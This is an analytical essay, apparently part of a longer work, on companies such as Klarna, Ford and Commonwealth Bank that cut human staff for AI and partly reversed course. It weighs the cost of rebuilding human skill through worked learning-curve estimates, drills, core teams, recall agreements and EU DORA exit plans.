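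### Who Klarna's 700 workers were

In early 2024, Klarna introduced an AI customer service assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. Klarna's service workers already had an AI adviser that helped them work faster. The new assistant talked to customers and resolved their problems itself, including refunds and returns, so it was an early and fairly simple AI agent.

According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, Klarna's AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It did "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents," meaning human service workers. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, were about as satisfied as they were with human agents, and came back with the same problem 25 percent less often. These figures come from Klarna and OpenAI, which both had an interest in making the assistant look good.

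In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna bought its customer service from outside providers. It had needed about 3,000 of their workers on average and now needed a little over 2,000. Many later accounts, such as The Independent's *Klarna's AI replaced 700 workers* (2025), treated the 700 figure as a count of people who lost their jobs, though Klarna had not employed them. Klarna did lay off about 800 of its own employees in 2022, but Siemiatkowski said that this was because investors' mood had changed and that none of the 800 worked in customer service.

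The figure of 700 therefore refers to work that Klarna stopped buying from suppliers. It expected to spend $40 million less on them that year, or about $57,000 for each full-time worker it no longer needed. Siemiatkowski later said that these workers had moved to other assignments and nobody had lost a job, according to CX Dive. That may be true, but Klarna wasn't their employer. Shares in the call-center company Teleperformance fell sharply after Klarna's announcement, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

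Klarna used to employ its own service workers. Sifted reported that Klarna was transferring 250 of them to the outsourcing company Foundever, while most of the in-house team would stay. Payments Dive reported a transfer to Foundever affecting staff in ten countries. Both transfers apparently happened in 2023, which would explain how Siemiatkowski could say in 2024 that Klarna employed no service workers. So Klarna had outsourced much of this work, as Railtrack did with track maintenance, before the assistant took over any of it.

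Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but reduced the need for workers by less than a quarter. It probably took mostly quick questions, and Siemiatkowski's example was customers asking whether they had paid. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's documents accurately and soon passed him to a person. More than 2,000 people still answered Klarna's customers every day, and they got the harder cases.

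### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025, Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality." Klarna had not hired for over a year, but it now wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that Klarna had so far hired only two freelancers. They were part of a pilot in which people could choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Siemiatkowski called it an "Uber type of setup" and hoped to recruit enthusiastic customers. Klarna later recruited such customers, and he said that satisfaction with these workers was "through the roof."

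The Independent reported that Klarna intended the freelancers to eventually replace the few thousand people it still used through outsourcing companies. The pilot was therefore mainly a plan to change who did the human part of the work, not to take work back from the AI. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first."

Klarna also moved some of its own staff into customer service. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, relays a Business Insider report, based on three employees' accounts, that they came from marketing, engineering and legal teams. Managers had told them their old roles were no longer a priority. Nobody outside the company knows how many people moved, so it is hard to say whether Klarna had too few service workers or too many people in other teams.

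Meanwhile, the AI's share of the work seems to have grown. Computer Weekly reported that it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 in early 2024 if the two figures count the same thing. It also reported that Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, while revenue doubled. Siemiatkowski says headcount fell further, from 7,000 to 3,000, and credits AI, but the 2022 layoffs and the transfers to Foundever must account for some of that drop.

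In October 2026, Bussewitz still listed Klarna among the companies that had changed course, but the only evidence was its recruitment the year before. Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 and also wants it to rely less on outsourced service workers. AI would answer easy questions, and human help would become what he calls a "VIP experience." Klarna now seems to think that customers should have the option of talking to a person, but that AI should still do most of the work.

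Klarna's experience is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to return to human work. If its assistant had failed in May 2025, the company would have needed perhaps a third more service workers. It could have bought their time from the same suppliers, which were already handling customer service for other companies.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford's problem was closer to the loss of process knowledge at AccComp. In June 2026, its executives told reporters that the company had relied too much on automation for maintaining vehicle quality. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could give AI its design requirements and get a high-quality product. According to Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, the company had hired 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards," over three years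 to help fix the problem.

TechSpot reported that experienced engineers had left Ford, and that much of what they knew was missing from the data used to train the AI systems. They had learned over several generations of vehicles which designs tend to fail, but often nobody had written it down. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), Poon was vague about why they left, and Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. Some of the engineers may have lost their jobs in those cuts, but there is no good evidence that Ford dismissed them because it had AI.

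Not all of the 350 engineers Ford added were rehires, either. Transport Topics reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, quotes a Ford statement that the company added them "through internal promotions or new talent." Engineers who were promoted internally had never left Ford. The total is also uncertain, because Ford's press release, Ford (2026), puts it at roughly 300.

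### What Ford's AI did

Ford has described its assembly-line camera system in more detail than its other systems. A smartphone at a workstation photographs part of the vehicle, such as an electrical connector, and a model trained on pictures of good and bad assemblies checks whether the part is assembled correctly (WardsAuto, 2026). If it isn't, the system alerts a worker, who can usually push the connector fully into place in a second. If the fault reaches the end of the line, the repair may take several hours. The system has carried out 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 problems that Ford thinks a person might have missed, about one in every 375 inspections.

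This is probably not the AI that disappointed Ford. MVPro Media dates the system's introduction to early 2024, when Ford was already hiring veteran engineers. The company has since expanded the system, which now runs in 33 plants worldwide, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*. Poon was talking about an earlier stage, vehicle design. A camera that can detect a loose connector can't detect that an engineer put the connector where water will get into it.

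The veterans work mostly on design and have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly reviews to find likely failures before the drawings reach a factory. They also train junior engineers and reprogram the AI tools, which includes deciding what data the tools are trained on. The title of the Transport Topics article calls them quality inspectors, but they didn't replace the cameras. When Ford prepared its Kentucky Truck Plant to build the 2026 Expedition, it added 203 human inspectors and used six times as many AI inspection tools as for the previous year's model.

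Ford brought back human judgement where its automated systems lacked it and used some of it to improve those systems, so it did not return to human-executed work either. Rosenholtz suspects that the veterans are training their own replacements. If so, Ford may face the same problem again when they retire, unless the junior engineers learn as much from the weekly reviews as the AI tools do.

### How much better Ford's cars became

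Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the research firm JD Power's 2026 Initial Quality Study, which asks owners about problems in the first 90 days. It had ranked tenth a year earlier and, by its own account, 15th in 2023. Ford owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles, down 41, or about 21 percent, from the year before.

The engineers can't take credit for all of this. The whole industry improved that year, according to JD Power (2026). Ford had also put engineering, manufacturing and suppliers under a single manager in 2023, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, and involved suppliers earlier in design. Its biggest improvement was in infotainment (the screens and the software behind them), where it had set up a 40-person software quality team and more than 100,000 automated tests that use AI. Veteran hardware engineers probably contributed little to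 that improvement.

Ford looks worse on recalls. By late June 2026, it had already issued 51 that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles, The Next Web reported. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is fair because many of them concern vehicles that Ford designed years ago. It will also take years to find out whether the veterans' design reviews work, because a survey of the first 90 days can't detect a part that fails after five years.

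Even so, hiring them was probably a good bet. If each veteran costs Ford $250,000 a year, all 350 would cost less than $90 million a year. That is under 2 percent of the $4.8 billion a year that, according to Rogelberg, recalls were costing Ford by mid-2024. Ford was also lucky to need only a few hundred people and to have suppliers that employed engineers with similar experience. The Barrow shipyard had no such companies nearby to hire from when it needed submarine designers.

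### Commonwealth Bank's canceled cuts

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because a new AI voice bot was answering customers' calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls staff had to take. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that union members said calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank backed down. It admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the 45 jobs.

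Fisher describes the bank as "rehiring staff," but most of the 45 workers had probably not left. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reported that the bank let them choose between staying in their jobs, moving to another role or leaving. Only a few weeks had passed, so they had little time to forget how to do the work. The case is more useful as a warning about measurement, because the bank judged that it could manage without these people when, by the union's account, it had too few people to answer the phones.

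### Surveys and forecasts of rehiring

Companies often keep such reversals quiet, so researchers have tried to count them with surveys. *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (TechSpot and Tilo, 2026) reports the figures below, most of which are forecasts.

| Firm | What it sells | Finding or forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | Staffing and recruitment | About 29% of companies had rehired for roles they had eliminated | Survey of 2,000 hiring managers |
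| Gartner, October 2025 | Research and advice for executives | 20% of customer service departments had cut staff because of AI | Survey of 321 customer service leaders |
| Gartner, February 2026 | As above | Half of companies that cut customer service jobs will refill them under new titles by 2027 | Forecast |
| Gartner, September 2026 | As above | 30% of employees laid off because AI replaced them will need to be rehired by 2029 | Forecast |
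| Forrester, late 2025 | Research and advice for executives | About half of layoffs attributed to AI will be quietly reversed | Forecast |

Of these surveys, only Robert Half's included a question about whether companies had rehired. Rehiring rates were highest in finance (44 percent), human resources (35 percent) and technology (32 percent). Asked what had gone wrong, about 40 percent of managers said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38 percent said they had underestimated the need for people to check quality. But Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an obvious interest in concluding that they cut too much.

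The 29 percent counts companies, so one that cut 100 jobs and refilled two counts as much as one that refilled them all. It also doesn't show that the same people came back, since Bussewitz describes the survey as covering people hired to do "the same or similar work" as the eliminated jobs. Rehiring the same people matters for human execution capacity, because a new employee would have to learn the firm's exceptions.

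TechSpot also mentions a study of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies that found a steady rise in rehiring. Worker records are better evidence than managers' impressions, but a company may rehire someone for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Gartner's forecast that half of companies will refill their customer service jobs covers only companies that cut those jobs. If one department in five made cuts and half of those reverse them, one department in ten will refill jobs. The September forecast, that employers will need to rehire 30 percent of the people they laid off, implies that they will manage without the other 70 percent. Gartner expects rehiring often to cost significantly more than keeping people would have. It recommends that companies use AI to reshape jobs instead of just cutting them, which may be sensible, though Gartner also sells advice on how to do it.

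In a less noticed part of its forecast, Forrester expects most companies to use the occasion to hire cheaper workers abroad. People would then be doing the job again, but the new hires would need training from someone who knew the work, and the people who knew it best might be the ones the company had laid off.

### What former employees ask for

Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that many people don't want to go back to a company that laid them off. SHL sells tests and other tools for hiring, so it too benefits when companies recruit. Those who would consider returning ask for more money and want to know how AI will affect their chances of promotion. Beaumont thinks the lost trust is very hard to rebuild. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, advises workers considering a return to ask for a one-year renewable contract, with a payment if the company ends it early.

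A firm that plans to call former staff back in an emergency should therefore expect some of them to refuse and others to bargain. It would be in a stronger position if it agreed terms with them before they left, such as a yearly fee for staying available and a few paid days of practice.

### Why early reversals look easy

Most of the reversals came quickly. Commonwealth Bank reversed course within weeks, and Klarna began recruiting about 15 months after it announced what its assistant could do. Ford hired over a longer period, but many of the people it wanted had kept working as engineers, some at its suppliers. Few of the people in these cases had stopped doing this kind of work, so their skills had little time to fade.

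McDonald's spent three years trying AI for drive-through orders and then ended the effort, as Ivanova recounts. The system's errors included an order for ice cream with bacon and another for 260 Chicken McNuggets. A new employee can learn to take orders in days, so even a long break from human order-taking would have done McDonald's little harm.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Companies reverse course early when the AI disappoints them early, and so little time has passed that they can still find people who know the work. A company whose AI works well has no reason to go back. It keeps cutting staff, stops training beginners and doesn't appear in surveys of rehiring, although it may be losing more human capacity than any of the companies that rehired.

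The AI in these cases was also much weaker than the agents of late 2026. Klarna's assistant in 2024 repeated text from documents, and Ford's cameras decide whether a part passes or fails. Better agents should give companies fewer reasons to reverse within a year or two. The reversals that still happen would tend to come later, after a supplier collapses or the law changes, when former employees have been out of practice for much longer. The ease of the early reversals may therefore make managers too confident about later ones.

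### Customer support with an AI adviser

If a firm brings people back to work with AI advice, they may also learn from it. The best evidence comes from customer support, the kind of work that Klarna automated. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. An AI system followed their chats with customers and suggested replies and links to technical documents, but the workers decided what to send.

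The company introduced the system gradually, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet. Workers with AI resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced gained about 30 percent. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience who used AI did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not use it.

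When the software failed, workers got no suggestions but were still more productive than they had been before they had AI, so those gains did not come entirely from the software. The improvement during these outages was greatest among those who had used the system for longer, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned better ways to solve problems and explain the answers, and kept using them without help.

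This seems to conflict with Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which developers with access to AI learned less about a new programming library. The results may differ because people used the help differently. Support workers had to read each suggestion, judge whether it suited the customer and handle the reply, dozens of times a week. Many of the developers had the AI write or repair code they never had to understand. Support work is also more repetitive, so a good answer to one customer is soon useful for another.

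The outages were rare and short, so they don't show how long the learning would have lasted without AI. Most of the benefit went to people who were still learning the job, and none of them had spent years away from it while an agent did the work. For a firm planning to return work to people, the study is therefore better evidence about training recruits than about restoring veterans' skills.

The company introduced the system in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT and well before AI agents. Its suggestions were often imperfect, so workers had a reason to read them. A system from late 2026 might be right so often that workers send its replies without reading them, and they would then probably learn much less.

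The system was also trained on the company's own chats, so its suggestions could show beginners what the best workers did. Klarna could train a similar system as long as people still answer a good share of its customers. A firm whose AI agent has handled every chat for ten years would have only human examples at least ten years old, about products it may no longer sell.

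## What a return costs: the cases compared

Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts within weeks, while Britain took 13 years to commission the submarine Astute after signing the contract for it. The cases below run roughly from easiest recovery to hardest, followed by three in which nobody has measured a recovery.

| Case | What it lost | For how long | What revealed the loss | Who still had the skill | Recovery |
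|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Nothing yet, because most staff had not left | Weeks | A union dispute over rising calls | The same staff | Weeks |
| JPMorgan Chase | Direct control of its computer systems | Under two years | No failure; new managers wanted the work back | The staff who had moved to IBM | Staff began returning after four months |
| Klarna | Some human customer service | About 15 months | The chief executive's view that quality had fallen | Outsourcing companies | Only a small pilot; AI still does most of the work |
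| Ford | Knowledge of which designs tend to fail | Unclear | Quality problems | Former employees and suppliers' engineers | Three years of hiring; long-term results unknown |
| British railway | Knowledge of the track and the ability to judge repairs | About eight years | A fatal derailment | The contractors' crews | 13 months for the workers; gaps in cost records seven years later |
| AccComp | Accounting for depreciation differences | Seven years | Questions from clients and the tax office | The software's maker and a few experienced staff | Clear progress after 1.5 to 2.5 years |
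| Lockheed | Production experience | A slump of a few years, without a full stop | Rising labor hours | The workers it kept | Hours peaked again in 1980, after output had recovered |
| Barrow shipyard | Design, building and testing of nuclear submarines | Eight years between starting boats, almost 20 between designs | Delays, fully recognized five years into the contract | An American shipyard | First boat almost five years late |
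| Airline pilots | Navigating without the computer | Years | A simulator test | One of the 16 pilots flew the test without a significant error | Unknown |
| Polish endoscopists | Perhaps some care in searching for polyps | About three months | Lower detection on days without AI | The same doctors | Unknown |
| Software developers | The chance to learn a new code library | About half an hour | A quiz without AI | Developers who had worked without AI | Unknown |

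### What made recovery easier

Whether people were still doing the work mattered more than how long a firm had gone without it. AccComp and the railway had each given up the work for seven or eight years, but the railway got its workers back much faster because they had never stopped repairing track. Still, the two factors are hard to separate, because the longer a gap lasts, the more people retire or change careers.

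Every firm that recovered a lost skill got help from people who still had it, and those people often worked for someone else. Such help can be expensive, since, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out, a software supplier gains bargaining power as its customers lose the ability to do the work themselves. AccComp at least had a supplier whose staff understood the accounting. The supplier of a general-purpose AI agent may employ nobody who has settled an insurance claim, so it could provide an insurer with another agent or advice, but not a trained claims handler.

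Firms took longer to recover information than to recover staff. Network Rail could transfer track workers quickly, but some of the records it needed had never been kept. A firm that discovers its loss late, as AccComp did, must correct old work as well as relearn the skill. Of these firms, only Lockheed could see its loss in figures it already collected.

These cases are a poor guide to the average cost of a return because researchers and journalists chose them when something went wrong or the reversal made a good story. They leave out firms that considered a return and gave up, and firms that switched back so smoothly that nobody wrote about it. Frimpong also found little evidence about what happens inside organizations after they withdraw an AI system.

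### What a firm has to pay for

A firm that returns to human-executed work has to hire and train people. It then has to accept slower work and more mistakes, and it will often want to keep paying for the agent in the meantime.

Hiring is harder if other firms are hiring too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that dependence on a few underlying AI models creates a single point of failure. The warning concerns failures that spread from agent to agent, but they would also affect the labor market. If one widely used model became unavailable, dozens of insurers might look for claims handlers in the same week.

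Training takes up the time of the few people who can still do the job. Suppose the insurer in the kitchen example asks each of its six remaining handlers to teach three recruits. It can train only 18 people at once, and the unusual claims the six normally settle will pile up.

Accuracy declined about twice as fast as speed in the skill-decay experiments. A manager who counts only closed claims could therefore miss the mistakes and conclude too early that the department has recovered.

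The agent's mistakes can also remain in a firm's records after the firm stops using it. Frimpong notes that organizations often record an AI system's outputs as if they were facts. If the insurer dropped its agent because the agent mistook burst pipes for slow leaks, the customers' claim histories would still contain those errors. Someone would have to check the histories, or the new handlers would rely on the errors.

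Running the agent alongside people means paying twice for the same work, but it is probably worth the cost. Where their results differ, the firm can find out which is right and perhaps discover a step that people have forgotten, as AccComp might have done. The firms that most need a parallel run may be unable to have one, because their supplier has collapsed or a regulator has banned the agent.

A sudden stop also leaves half-finished cases. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents regularly save their progress in a standard format so that another agent can take over mid-task. The same record would help a person take over if it were readable and included details such as what the agent had already promised the customer.

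If a firm can choose when to switch back to human-executed work, it should do so when little work is in progress. Benkard mentions that Lockheed moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft twice. The move in the middle of a production run went disastrously, while the one between two runs had very little effect. An accounts department might wait until it has closed the year's books.

Over the long run, the largest expense may be wages. Even a firm that has lost none of its expertise has to pay people every year for work that an agent did more cheaply.

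### An illustrative example

The forgetting equation that Benkard applied to Lockheed gives a rough estimate of what slower work could cost. The department below is invented, and the figures are illustrative.

Suppose a department needed 100 people to handle its cases. It then gives everything to an agent and does no manual work for 36 months. Each doubling of experience cuts the labor per case by 35 percent, and the department loses 4 percent of its experience a month. After 36 months it has 0.96³⁶, or 23 percent, of its old experience. The number of people it needs on its first day back is

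$$100 \times 0.23^{-0.621} \approx 249$$

The exponent, −0.621, is the value of $\theta$ that makes labor fall by 35 percent per doubling. The table gives results for other rates of forgetting. Its third column assumes that AI advice makes everyone 15 percent more productive, the average gain among customer-support workers in *Generative AI at Work*. The fourth assumes no advice, but that people did a tenth of the cases by hand throughout the 36 months.

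| Experience lost each month | People needed at first | With AI advice | With a tenth of cases done by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 249 | 217 | 208 |
| 1% | 125 | 109 | 122 |
| None | 100 | 87 | 100 |

The department needs fewer people as its staff practise. In the worst case, it would need about 149 people after a year back at full volume and 113 after three years. Over those three years, it would use about 136 more person-years of labor than it did before the reorganization. If each person costs $80,000 a year, that adds about $11 million to the usual $24 million.

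Few firms would hire 249 people if they expected to need just over half that many within about a year. But a smaller department recovers more slowly, because it handles fewer cases and so gains less experience. A department of 100 people with no advice could handle about 40 percent of its old volume at first, 49 percent after a year and 63 percent after three. It would have to turn customers away, pay contractors or let a backlog grow.

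The example rests on several assumptions:

- The department had worked at a steady rate for long enough before the stop that its experience had leveled off.
- The cases, rules and required quality are the same as before.
- Experience belongs to the department as a whole, so it doesn't matter who did the work.
- Recruits are available at once, and the figures leave out the cost of finding and teaching them.

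Changed rules alone could raise the number of people needed from 249 to about 311. This assumes that only 70 percent of the old experience still applies, the share Benkard estimated for the later version of the TriStar.

### Why aircraft figures may not fit offices

An office may have a much flatter learning curve than an aircraft factory. If each doubling of experience cut labor by only 10 percent, the department would need 125 people instead of 249, with the same 4 percent monthly loss. The Mississippi ambulance companies had an even flatter curve.

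Benkard notes that aircraft workers repeat some tasks only rarely. A claims handler who closes six claims a day handles more than 1,300 a year and should relearn the common types quickly. Also, few offices move experienced workers into unfamiliar jobs on the scale that Lockheed did.

Other differences make the office case worse. Lockheed never completely stopped building the TriStar, so it always had people who knew the work. Aircraft makers change their methods as little as possible once production starts. Executives told Benkard that even improvements could lower productivity by disrupting workers' routines. Offices change their forms, products and rules all the time, and an agent can adopt a new rule overnight without any person learning it.

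The formula also fails over long periods because it has no upper limit. After ten years without manual work, it implies the department would need 2,100 people, but a recruit who has never seen a claim is surely not 21 times slower than an expert. For routine office work, I expect the true figure after three years to be much nearer 125 than 249. Specialized work with few repetitions, such as AccComp's tax reports, could be closer to the higher figure.

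### Whether advice replaces skill or wears it down

AI advice makes a return cheaper at the start. The 15 percent gain may understate the benefit for a department full of recruits, since the least experienced support workers gained about 30 percent. With a 30 percent gain, the department that needed 249 people would need about 192.

People who always have advice may never learn to manage without it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) appears to support this, but its evidence consists of hypothetical scenarios written by a language model. The scenarios describe what could go wrong if AI agents took part in 2,078 computer-based job tasks. Of the 8,356 scenarios, 1,782 described workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the AI. In 97 percent of those, the agent was supporting a worker (augmentation) rather than replacing one (automation).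 Most described people who had stopped questioning or checking what the agent produced.

These are counts of imagined scenarios, not of events in real workplaces, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against using them to estimate how often such losses happen. They asked 45 workers to each rate the plausibility of ten scenarios from their own line of work, and the average score was 4 out of 5.

The 97 percent figure also depends on the study's definitions. Under automation, the agent does the task alone, so no worker remains in the task whose skill could fade. If the insurer's handlers had left because of the agent, that would probably have been classified as job displacement, and nearly all the displacement scenarios involved automation. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a firm keeps more capacity by handing a whole task to an agent. A firm that moves from an agent to an AI adviser gives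 its people more practice than they had before, even if they would learn more with no AI at all.

The worked example also shows how much learning a department can lose before advice leaves it worse off in the long run. Suppose advice makes people 15 percent more productive, but they learn less from each case than they would without it. With the steep aircraft learning curve, the department ends up worse off if people learn less than about 80 percent as much from an advised case as from an unaided one. With the flatter curve, in which labor falls by 10 percent per doubling, the threshold is about 40 percent.

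Nobody has measured that percentage for experienced office workers. For the support workers in *Generative AI at Work*, it may have been above 100, since they stayed more productive when the software failed. For the developers who repeatedly had AI repair their code, it was probably very low. The difference seems to depend on whether the worker or the AI does the thinking, so a firm can influence it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring experts to give detailed reasons for their judgements, or to describe in advance how a decision might fail. They would reserve this for uncertain or important cases, because people who get too many requests start approving them automatically.

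Advice probably replaces more knowledge than it destroys in the first year or two of a return, when the alternative is an untrained recruit working alone. The danger of losing knowledge grows later, when the department's figures look good and nobody remembers why the handlers are supposed to form their own view.

### Doing a share of the work by hand

A firm can avoid some of these costs by keeping people in practice while the agent works. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system that assigns work should occasionally give people tasks an agent could do more efficiently, purely to maintain their skills. They have not tested this idea.

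In the worked example, doing a tenth of the cases by hand lowered the number of people a return would need at first from 249 to 208. The manual work would take ten people at the start and about 21 after three years, as the department's experience faded, for a total of about 45 person-years. It would save only about 25 person-years in the three years after the return, so it would not save labor overall even if the firm knew that it would have to go back.

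The formula probably understates the value of keeping a share of the work manual. It spreads experience evenly over the department, but ten people who handle ordinary cases every day should stay as good as they were. They could also teach recruits and notice when the agent starts making mistakes. A firm has better reasons to keep some manual work than the expectation that it will make a later return much cheaper.

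A random sample of ordinary cases is a good default for practice, but a firm that can practise only some kinds of work should probably start with decisions that are hard to check or undo. Tomašev and colleagues use the same two features to decide how much oversight a task needs. An insurer that offers a customer too little can pay more later, but it may never hear from someone whose valid claim it refused.

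### Drills

In a drill, the firm switches the agent off for a day and has people do the work. If 20 people take part four times a year, the drills take 80 working days, a little over a third of one person's working year. Drills are therefore among the options that take the least staff time.

Drills are a good way to find out what is missing. Staff may find that they can't release a payment, that the paper form has the wrong fields, or that nobody knows what happens to a claim after approval. But four days a year is too little practice to maintain a skill that people once used every day. Benkard cites the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who argued that organizations remember a routine largely by carrying it out.

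A drill may also overstate how well staff can handle claims without AI agents if the firm announces the date in advance and picks simple claims.

### A core team

A core team is a small group that does the ordinary work full-time and can train others. Its size determines how quickly the firm can grow. Suppose each member can teach three recruits at a time and training takes two months. A team of ten could add 90 people in six months and bring the department back to 100, while a team of four would need 16 months to reach the same size.

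Both figures are optimistic because they assume that every recruit succeeds and stays. Still, they show that cutting an already small team can greatly delay a return. The team also has to be large enough to survive resignations. After AccComp lost its one designated expert, its head of unit wanted know-how to come from the whole team and the team leader to help only when nobody else could solve a problem.

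For most firms, a core team is probably the best single investment. Its members do useful work every day, and they can check the agent and run the drills. But they need ordinary cases as well as exceptions, or they will end up like the insurer's six handlers.

### Recall agreements

A firm can also pay former employees to stay available. Paying 50 people 5 percent of their old salaries, plus ten days of paid practice each per year, would cost about five full salaries a year.

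That is inexpensive for 50 experienced people, but they become less useful each year. Some will retire, and others will have jobs they can't leave at short notice. Those who return will know the rules and products of several years ago. If the recall follows an industry-wide failure, a former handler who now works for another insurer may be needed there too. Recall agreements therefore make most sense in the first two or three years after a firm hands work to an agent, when it is also most likely to discover that the agent doesn't work well enough.

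### Training beginners on real cases

None of these measures lasts if agents take all the simple tasks that beginners learn from. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system that tracks what each junior employee can do and sends them real tasks slightly beyond their ability. An agent would help at first, for instance with a template or a partly finished draft, and do less as the employee improved. The researchers prefer this to having juniors watch an agent work.

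At the insurer, a trainee might start with claims for stolen bicycles, then move on to cracked hobs, and then to kitchens. The agent could list the questions to ask on the first ten kitchen claims, and on the next ten give its opinion only after the trainee had decided. The trainee's claims could come from the manual share, so the firm would not have to set aside extra work.

The proposal fits the results of the programming trial, but its weak point is the step that removes the agent's help. The agent will usually be faster than the trainee, so a busy manager has a strong reason to keep using it.

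Keeping trainees is another problem. Trainees used to put up with simple work because it led to a better job. If the firm needs only ten experts, most trainees can't move up and will leave once they are good enough to get a job elsewhere. A firm might have to train several people for each expert it wants to keep, unless it pays trainees well or can move them into other work that uses the same judgement.

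### Exit plans under DORA

The European Union already makes financial firms plan for the loss of a technology supplier. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, most insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. A firm needs an exit strategy for any outside supplier whose technology supports a critical or important function. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to clients.

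The firm must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must require the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period. An insurer could use that period to run people and the agent side by side, as long as the supplier can still operate.

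An agent that settles claims would probably fall under these rules if the insurer rented it from a technology company. But DORA doesn't require the insurer to keep people who can settle claims. A plan to switch to another supplier's agent might be enough, and bringing the service in-house could just mean running the software on the insurer's own computers. If the insurer built and runs the agent itself, the rules on leaving a supplier don't apply, although DORA's general business continuity requirements do.

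The requirement to test the plan could still be useful. An insurer whose plan relies on people could give them a normal day's 240 claims and count how many they close correctly. If they close 36, the insurer knows that its plan covers only the most urgent claims. It could not learn this from a list of former handlers' telephone numbers.

Frimpong proposes a separate checklist for withdrawing AI systems in any industry. It includes preserving a record of the decisions the system influenced, repairing harm and naming who is responsible after the system is gone. Frimpong thinks organizations will plausibly adopt it only if regulators or large customers enforce it and if employees can report problems safely.

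### Pressure from competitors

That pessimism seems justified, because a firm that keeps human capacity pays for it every month and may never need it. Suppose two insurers use equally good agents. One keeps six people for exceptions, and the other keeps six for exceptions plus a core team of ten. The second pays much more in wages to handle the same claims, and its customers can't see what the extra money buys. AccComp's accounting manager described the same pressure to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, saying that manual fixed-asset work consumed almost the entire profit margin.

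A shared supplier further weakens the incentive to keep a backup. If one insurer's agent fails while its competitors' agents keep working, it loses customers to them. But if all the insurers rely on the same model and it fails, none is worse off than the others, and customers have nowhere better to go. It can therefore be in each insurer's interest to keep no backup, even though customers would be better off if some insurers kept one.

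Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem with safety checks. Agents in a competitive market may skip expensive checks to be faster or cheaper than their rivals. To prevent this, the researchers propose "safety floors", mandatory checks for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions and handling health data. Their proposal covers checks on what agents do, but a regulator could set a similar minimum for human capacity. It might require insurers to show each year that people can handle a certain share of urgent claims without an agent. Every insurer would then bear a similar cost, so none could undercut the others by letting its last handlers go.

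A minimum would be hard to set well. Limits on how long pilots can go without flying did not keep the pilots in NASA's tests good at navigating. A rule for insurers that counted handlers or hours of practice could fail in the same way, while a rule based on how many real claims people settle correctly would cost more to enforce. Any minimum would also waste money on work that nobody will need to do by hand again, and regulators are no better than firms at predicting which work that is.
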